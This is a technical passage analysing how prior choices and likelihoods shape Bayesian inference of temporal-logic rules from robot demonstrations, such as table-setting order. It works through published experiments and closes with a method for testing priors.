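The prior alone ranks the formulas that fit under the satisfaction-only likelihood, but its influence fades quickly under the size principle. Each demonstration then doubles the odds of an extra clause that holds in every demonstration, so lowering the clause's prior odds tenfold delays its inference by only three or four demonstrations. A robot that sees three demonstrations is still within that delay, so the prior often decides which rule it infers.

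### How many demonstrations outweigh a penalty

Take two formulas that both fit n demonstrations, where the longer one has one extra clause. Let r be the prior probability of the longer formula divided by that of the shorter one. The posterior odds of the longer formula are then

- r under the satisfaction-only likelihood
- r × 2ⁿ under the size principle.

In the second case, the longer formula leads once 2ⁿ exceeds 1/r.

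| Prior penalty r | Demonstrations until the longer formula leads | Demonstrations until it has 95% of the pair's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 15 |

If the longer formula has k extra clauses and each multiplies its prior probability by r, the odds in its favour are (r × 2ⁿ)ᵏ, which pass 1 at the same n for every k. The shortest fitting formula is the most probable below that n, and the longest is above it. A formula of intermediate length is therefore the most probable only when the demonstrations have ruled out everything longer.

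### The table example under two penalties

Suppose the prior multiplies a rule's probability by r for each clause added to R0 (place all three objects). With r = 0.7, after the first two demonstrations R0 has weight 1, R1 (R0 plus the plate before the fork) has weight 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and R2 (R1 plus the plate before the glass) has weight 0.49 × 16 = 7.84. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities in the first row below. The third demonstration violates R2, and the later ones are assumed to follow the intended rule, R1.

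| Demonstrations | R0, R1, R2 with r = 0.7 | R0, R1, R2 with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.85, 0 | 0.56, 0.44, 0 |
| 4 | 0.08, 0.92, 0 | 0.38, 0.62, 0 |
| 6 | 0.02, 0.98, 0 | 0.14, 0.86, 0 |

With the mild penalty, a rule with an accidental order is the most probable until the third demonstration rules it out. With the harsh penalty, the learner ignores the order that the person cares about until the fourth demonstration. Under the satisfaction-only likelihood, R0 would remain more probable than R1 indefinitely, by 59% to 41% with r = 0.7 and by 91% to 9% with r = 0.1.

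These two penalties are close to the priors of Shah and colleagues. Their prior over sets of chains makes R1 0.78 times as probable as R0, and their prior over forests makes it 0.1 times as probable. However, the prior over sets of chains excludes R2.

The result also depends on which demonstrations the person gives. If the person chooses at random among the three orders that R1 permits, the plate goes down before the glass two times in three, so the probability that R2 fits all n demonstrations is (2/3)ⁿ. With r = 0.7, the chance that R1 is the MAP formula is 33% after one demonstration, 56% after two, 70% after three and 80% after four. With r = 0.1, it is zero after each of the first three demonstrations and 80% after the fourth. From the fourth demonstration onwards, the two priors always give the same MAP formula.

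Until then they make different mistakes. A robot that follows R2 never puts the glass down first, but every table it sets is acceptable. A robot that follows R0 and picks an order at random puts the fork before the plate half the time. The milder penalty therefore does less harm in this task, although it produces the wrong formula with more confidence. It would do more harm if the unnecessary clause kept the robot from finishing the job.

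PriTL, which learns formulas with probabilities attached, shows the same kind of switch as the data grow. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), one task required *a* to hold at some point and *b* to hold then or later. From a sample of 10, PriTL inferred only that *b* eventually holds with a probability above 0.97. From larger samples, it added that *a* eventually holds, but not that *b* must hold at the same time as *a* or later. On another task, it added the second requirement only when the sample grew from 40 to 50.

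### Three simulated tasks

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of priors. They kept the size-principle likelihood fixed and switched the prior between sets of chains and forests on three simulated tasks. In each task, an agent had to avoid five threats and visit several points.

| Task | Required order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | four points in a fixed sequence | forests closer to the true rule with few demonstrations; only sets of chains recovered it exactly with more |
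| 2 | three of five points in sequence | both priors had the true rule in their top five from 10 demonstrations |
| 3 | none among five points | both priors had the true rule as the MAP formula from 10 demonstrations; forests added more superfluous orders |

In the third task, varied behaviour quickly removes accidental orders. Five points have 20 possible requirements of the form "this one before that one". If the agent visits the points in random order, each requirement holds in all n demonstrations with probability 1/2ⁿ. On average, 0.6 of the 20 requirements still hold after five demonstrations and 0.02 after ten. With so few accidental orders left, inference should find the true rule with either prior, and it did.

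The results on the first task are harder to explain. The true rule contains every available clause: five threats, four visits and all six order clauses. No other formula can have a higher likelihood. Under the forest prior, the closest alternative leaves the last two points unordered. It has one clause fewer and ten times the prior probability, so the true rule should become more probable at the fourth demonstration. After 30 demonstrations, the true rule should be more probable by a factor of 2³⁰/10, or about 100 million. Yet the forest prior failed to recover the full order from 30 demonstrations. The observed advantage with few demonstrations is also the opposite of what these calculations predict, since under sets of chains the true rule should be the most probable after the first demonstration.

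If the agents obeyed the rule and the code matched the printed settings, the prior cannot have caused that failure, and the search probably did. Shah and colleagues approximated each posterior with 10,000 steps of a random walk, and changing the prior also changes how the walk moves between formulas. A walk through forests may have had trouble reaching a single long chain. The comparison therefore tests each prior together with its search.

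### Fork before spoon

Shah and colleagues then used a real table, where six people gave 71 demonstrations. The true rule had 12 clauses: one for avoiding the centrepiece, eight for placing the pieces, and three for the order of the two plates and the bowl. With sets of chains, the true rule was among the five most probable formulas for every number of demonstrations tested. With forests and all 71 demonstrations, the MAP formula also required placing the fork before the spoon, which four of the demonstrations violated.

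Shah and colleagues see a bias towards longer chains in the forest prior, which would explain the extra clause, but their printed settings imply the opposite bias here too. For the eight pieces of the dinner table, adding the clause "fork before spoon" to the true order multiplies the prior probability by 0.39 under sets of chains and by 0.1, about a quarter as much, under forests.

Forests have wider support than sets of chains, which can lead to extra order clauses. Suppose the plate happens to go down first in every demonstration, while the order of the other two objects varies. Forests can express the rule that the plate must precede both, unlike sets of chains. After two such demonstrations, the posterior still contains fewer order clauses on average under forests (0.70 against 0.86). After three it contains more (1.11 against 0.93), so a coincidence that lasts long enough leads to more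 extra order clauses under forests.

This does not explain the clause about the fork and the spoon, because both priors include the true rule both with and without that clause. Sets of chains can express the longer rule as one chain of three, one chain of two and three single pieces. The likelihood is the same under both priors, so the posterior odds between the two formulas can differ between the priors only by that factor of four.

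The treatment of violations matters much more. Each demonstration that violates a formula contributes a factor of ε to the likelihood, instead of 2 to the power of the formula's number of clauses. If the true rule, with 12 clauses, fits all 71 demonstrations, its likelihood is 2^(71 × 12) = 2⁸⁵². The longer rule, with 13 clauses, fits 67 and violates four, so its likelihood is 2^(67 × 13) × ε⁴ = 2⁸⁷¹ × ε⁴. The ratio of the longer rule's likelihood to the true rule's is 2¹⁹ × ε⁴. Even after the forest prior multiplies this ratio by 0.1, the longer rule has the higher posterior probability whenever ε is above about 0.07.

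Shah and colleagues wanted one violation to cancel four satisfying demonstrations, which requires an ε of about 2⁻⁴⁸ for a 12-clause formula. The longer rule would then have no chance. But the printed expression for ε gives about 103 for this task, which looks like the size of a logarithm. If the program used 103 as the likelihood itself, the longer rule would be favoured by about six trillion to one under forests, and by even more under sets of chains. A top-five list can hide such a preference because it can include the true rule even when a stricter rule ranks first.

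So the case that looks most like an effect of the prior may come from one constant in the likelihood, or from the search. It also shows that a habit can look very much like a rule. *TaPeR* (2026), a method for recovering the order of a task's steps, makes this explicit by calculating the probability that one step tends to precede another. It starts from a uniform prior on how often the first step precedes the second, then calculates the posterior probability that it does so more than half the time. If the order is the same in all n demonstrations, this probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

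For the table example, this gives a 94% probability that the plate goes before the fork after three demonstrations. The probability that the plate goes before the glass reaches 88% after two demonstrations and falls to 69% after the third. A more sceptical prior, equivalent to having seen four demonstrations of each order, lowers the first figure to 81%. With 67 cases out of 71, however, the fork before the spoon would be practically certain under either prior. That correctly describes what people tend to do, but it does not establish that they would object to the opposite order.

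### Experiments in which the prior mattered little

In other experiments, the prior had little effect on the inferred rule. BayesLTL, for example, was robust to its settings, probably because it had 40 labelled traces per problem. The penalty for a single clause would have to be below about 0.01 to make up for one additional misclassified trace, and the tests used 0.7. Kim and colleagues also mislabelled a quarter of the traces by swapping them between the two sets, and the inferred formulas still classified more than 90% of the original traces correctly on average.

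Different formulas can be equally accurate. On the largest problem of one planning domain, *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* reports an average of 114.5 different explanations per test, with an average accuracy of 0.99. The traces ruled out the bad formulas but left many good ones, so which one comes first still depends on the prior. The differences between these formulas could matter for a robot in a new situation.

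Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, varied the prior's support instead of its weights. Their rules are spatial, not temporal, such as "blue objects are north of red ones". The learner keeps clauses that all of a person's demonstrations satisfy and that random placement would be unlikely to satisfy. Cuellar and colleagues used three templates to infer rules from eight demonstrations by each of 35 participants.

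| Template | Average number of formulas checked | Average time | Overlap with the original's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 48,967 | 4.5 seconds | |
| looser | 470,465 | 60.6 seconds | 1.00 |
| stricter, without "north of" and "south of" | 29,559 | 2.6 seconds | 0.76 |

The overlap is the number of clauses two rules share, divided by the number that appear in either. The looser template gave exactly the same rules for every participant. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that their template imposed minimal bias.

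The set-up made that outcome likely. Before they began, participants saw eight arrangements built from 12 known rules and had to imitate the patterns. All 12 rules can be written as clauses that the original template allows, so the looser template could not add any of them, and the test mainly shows that the additional formulas did no harm. The stricter template removed relations that had been deliberately built into the arrangements, including the position of blue relative to red, so some loss was inevitable.

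The amount of evidence also helped. A clause about red objects applies to each of them, so eight demonstrations with three red objects each provide 24 chances to violate it. Cuellar and colleagues treat these chances as independent and keep a clause if the probability that every object satisfies it by accident is below 5%. With 24 objects, a clause passes if up to 88% of randomly placed objects would satisfy it. This much evidence would outweigh most differences in prior weight, but it would not make up for a missing relation.

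They also varied the reference behaviour. For 20 participants the learner compared the demonstrations with random placements, and for the other 15 with arrangements that people had made without instructions. The two groups gave the results similar ratings. This is some evidence that an artificial prior over behaviour can be good enough, though different rules could receive similar ratings.

### A margin that can be calculated

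A reader can sometimes use published likelihoods to test the prior without rerunning anything. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) scored eight candidate rules on six demonstrations in a grid world, without applying a prior. The true rule, the same as in the DISS experiments, was to avoid lava, recharge, and dry off before recharging if wet. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping. The scores below are natural logarithms of the likelihood, relative to an agent that acts at random.

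| Rule | Clauses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| avoid lava | 1 | −22 |
| recharge | 1 | 5 |
| dry off first | 1 | −10 |
| avoid lava, recharge | 2 | 4 |
| avoid lava, dry off first | 2 | −2 |
| recharge, dry off first | 2 | 15 |
| all three | 3 | 27 |

A prior that multiplies a rule's probability by r for each clause adds ln r per clause to its score. The full rule scores 27 + 3 ln r, which is the highest total for any r greater than e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100. Below that value, having no rule scores highest, with a score of zero, and no one- or two-clause rule scores highest at any value of r.

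Six demonstrations are enough here because this likelihood uses the agent's choices at every step. A designer could set the clause penalty to 0.7, 0.1 or 0.001 and get the same answer. The grammar used earlier for the table example penalised the order clause by a factor of 36,000, and a similar penalty would still be a problem here. The calculation covers only eight rules chosen by hand, so it does not show how the full rule would compare with a rule outside that list.

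In their conclusion, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say good priors are essential for avoiding overfitting or for learning from only one or two demonstrations. They also warn that a prior can make inference arbitrarily harder by outweighing any structure in the likelihood that would help a search. The forest results on the first simulated task may be an example. A prior that is harmless once the demonstrations are taken into account can still keep a search from finding the right formula.

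### When more demonstrations do not help

The likelihood can outweigh the prior only if it differs between the two rules. In DISS, the likelihood also depends on detours and other details of behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that DISS still cannot distinguish two tasks that lead to nearly the same behaviour in a given workspace "without strong priors or side information". In their example, the task requires the agent to avoid lava, but the workspace contains none. Even a thousand demonstrations there would not change the prior odds for the lava clause.

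Under the clause-counting likelihood, those odds would double each time, as they did for the candle at the far end of the table, so the learner would become nearly certain of the clause without any relevant evidence.

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, measured this kind of false confidence. They compared a learner that received only demonstrations with one that received two demonstrations, then performed the task itself and asked a simulated teacher whether each attempt was acceptable. Both learners received the same total number of executions. They ran 200 simulations with different true rules for each of six totals.

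The two learners ended up about equally confident, but the posterior of the learner that asked questions was closer to the true rule. The gap widened with more executions. The researchers suggest that identical demonstrations led the other learner to assign high probability to overly strict rules.

A badly matched prior is an unlikely cause of the learner's overconfidence, because the researchers drew the true rules from their own earlier priors. If the learner's prior and likelihood had both been accurate, its confidence would have been justified on average. The more probable cause is the likelihood, which treats a fifth identical demonstration as just as informative as the first. Softening the prior would only delay the problem by a few demonstrations, but asking about an order that nobody has shown can remove it.

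In a user study with five objects, people gave the robot two demonstrations and answered three questions. The MAP formula was exactly right for 14 of 21 people on one task and 2 of 6 on another, yet the robot never set the table incorrectly in the test runs afterwards. A robot can therefore behave correctly with a wrong formula, so a comparison of priors should look at behaviour as well as formulas.

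### How to test a prior

A useful test uses a range of priors that the designer would find defensible, while keeping the demonstrations and the likelihood fixed. For an order clause, r might range from 0.7 to 0.01. The test should also include at least one alternative vocabulary or set of operators, since these change the prior without changing any number in it.

1. Collect candidate formulas from all the priors in the range, and store the likelihood of each. Posteriors under any of the priors then follow by multiplication, without a new search.

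2. For each pair of leading formulas, calculate the penalty at which they swap places. If the longer one has k extra clauses and its log-likelihood is higher by d, the swap occurs at r = e^(−d/k). In the table example, R1 leads R0 after three demonstrations if r is above 1/8. A range from 0.7 to 0.01 includes 1/8, so three demonstrations are too few.

3. Widen the support and look for an excluded formula with a much higher likelihood, like the mixed-template rule in the air-combat exercises.

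4. Repeat the search several times with the same prior and different random starts. If these runs disagree as much as runs with different priors do, the comparison says little about the priors. This check could have caught the odd result for forests on the first simulated task.

5. Vary the likelihood too, especially the cost of a violation. For the fork and the spoon, that cost could change the odds by many orders of magnitude, while the choice between the two order priors changed them by a factor of four.

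6. Test on known rules that none of the priors generated. Rules drawn from a prior's own templates cannot show what the templates leave out.

When two defensible priors yield different rules, the designer needs a trace that satisfies one rule and violates the other. Random traces are a poor way to find one because success depends on luck. A systematic search does not have this problem. Roy and Huang used random traces to check formulas from a learner that had stopped early. On unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In simulated environments, 300 tests exposed only 21 of 135 wrong formulas, because the situations in which those formulas went wrong rarely came up.

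The prior can also influence which question a learner asks. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah have the robot perform the execution whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%. After the first two table demonstrations, the order glass, plate, fork has a 33% chance of being acceptable with r = 0.7 and a 90% chance with r = 0.1. For the order fork, plate, glass, the chances are 9% and 64%. The robot with r = 0.7 would therefore try placing the glass first, and the robot with r = 0.1 would try placing the fork first. If the person accepts the glass-first order, R2 is ruled out, and if they reject the fork-first order, R0 is ruled out. Together, those two answers leave only R1 under either prior.
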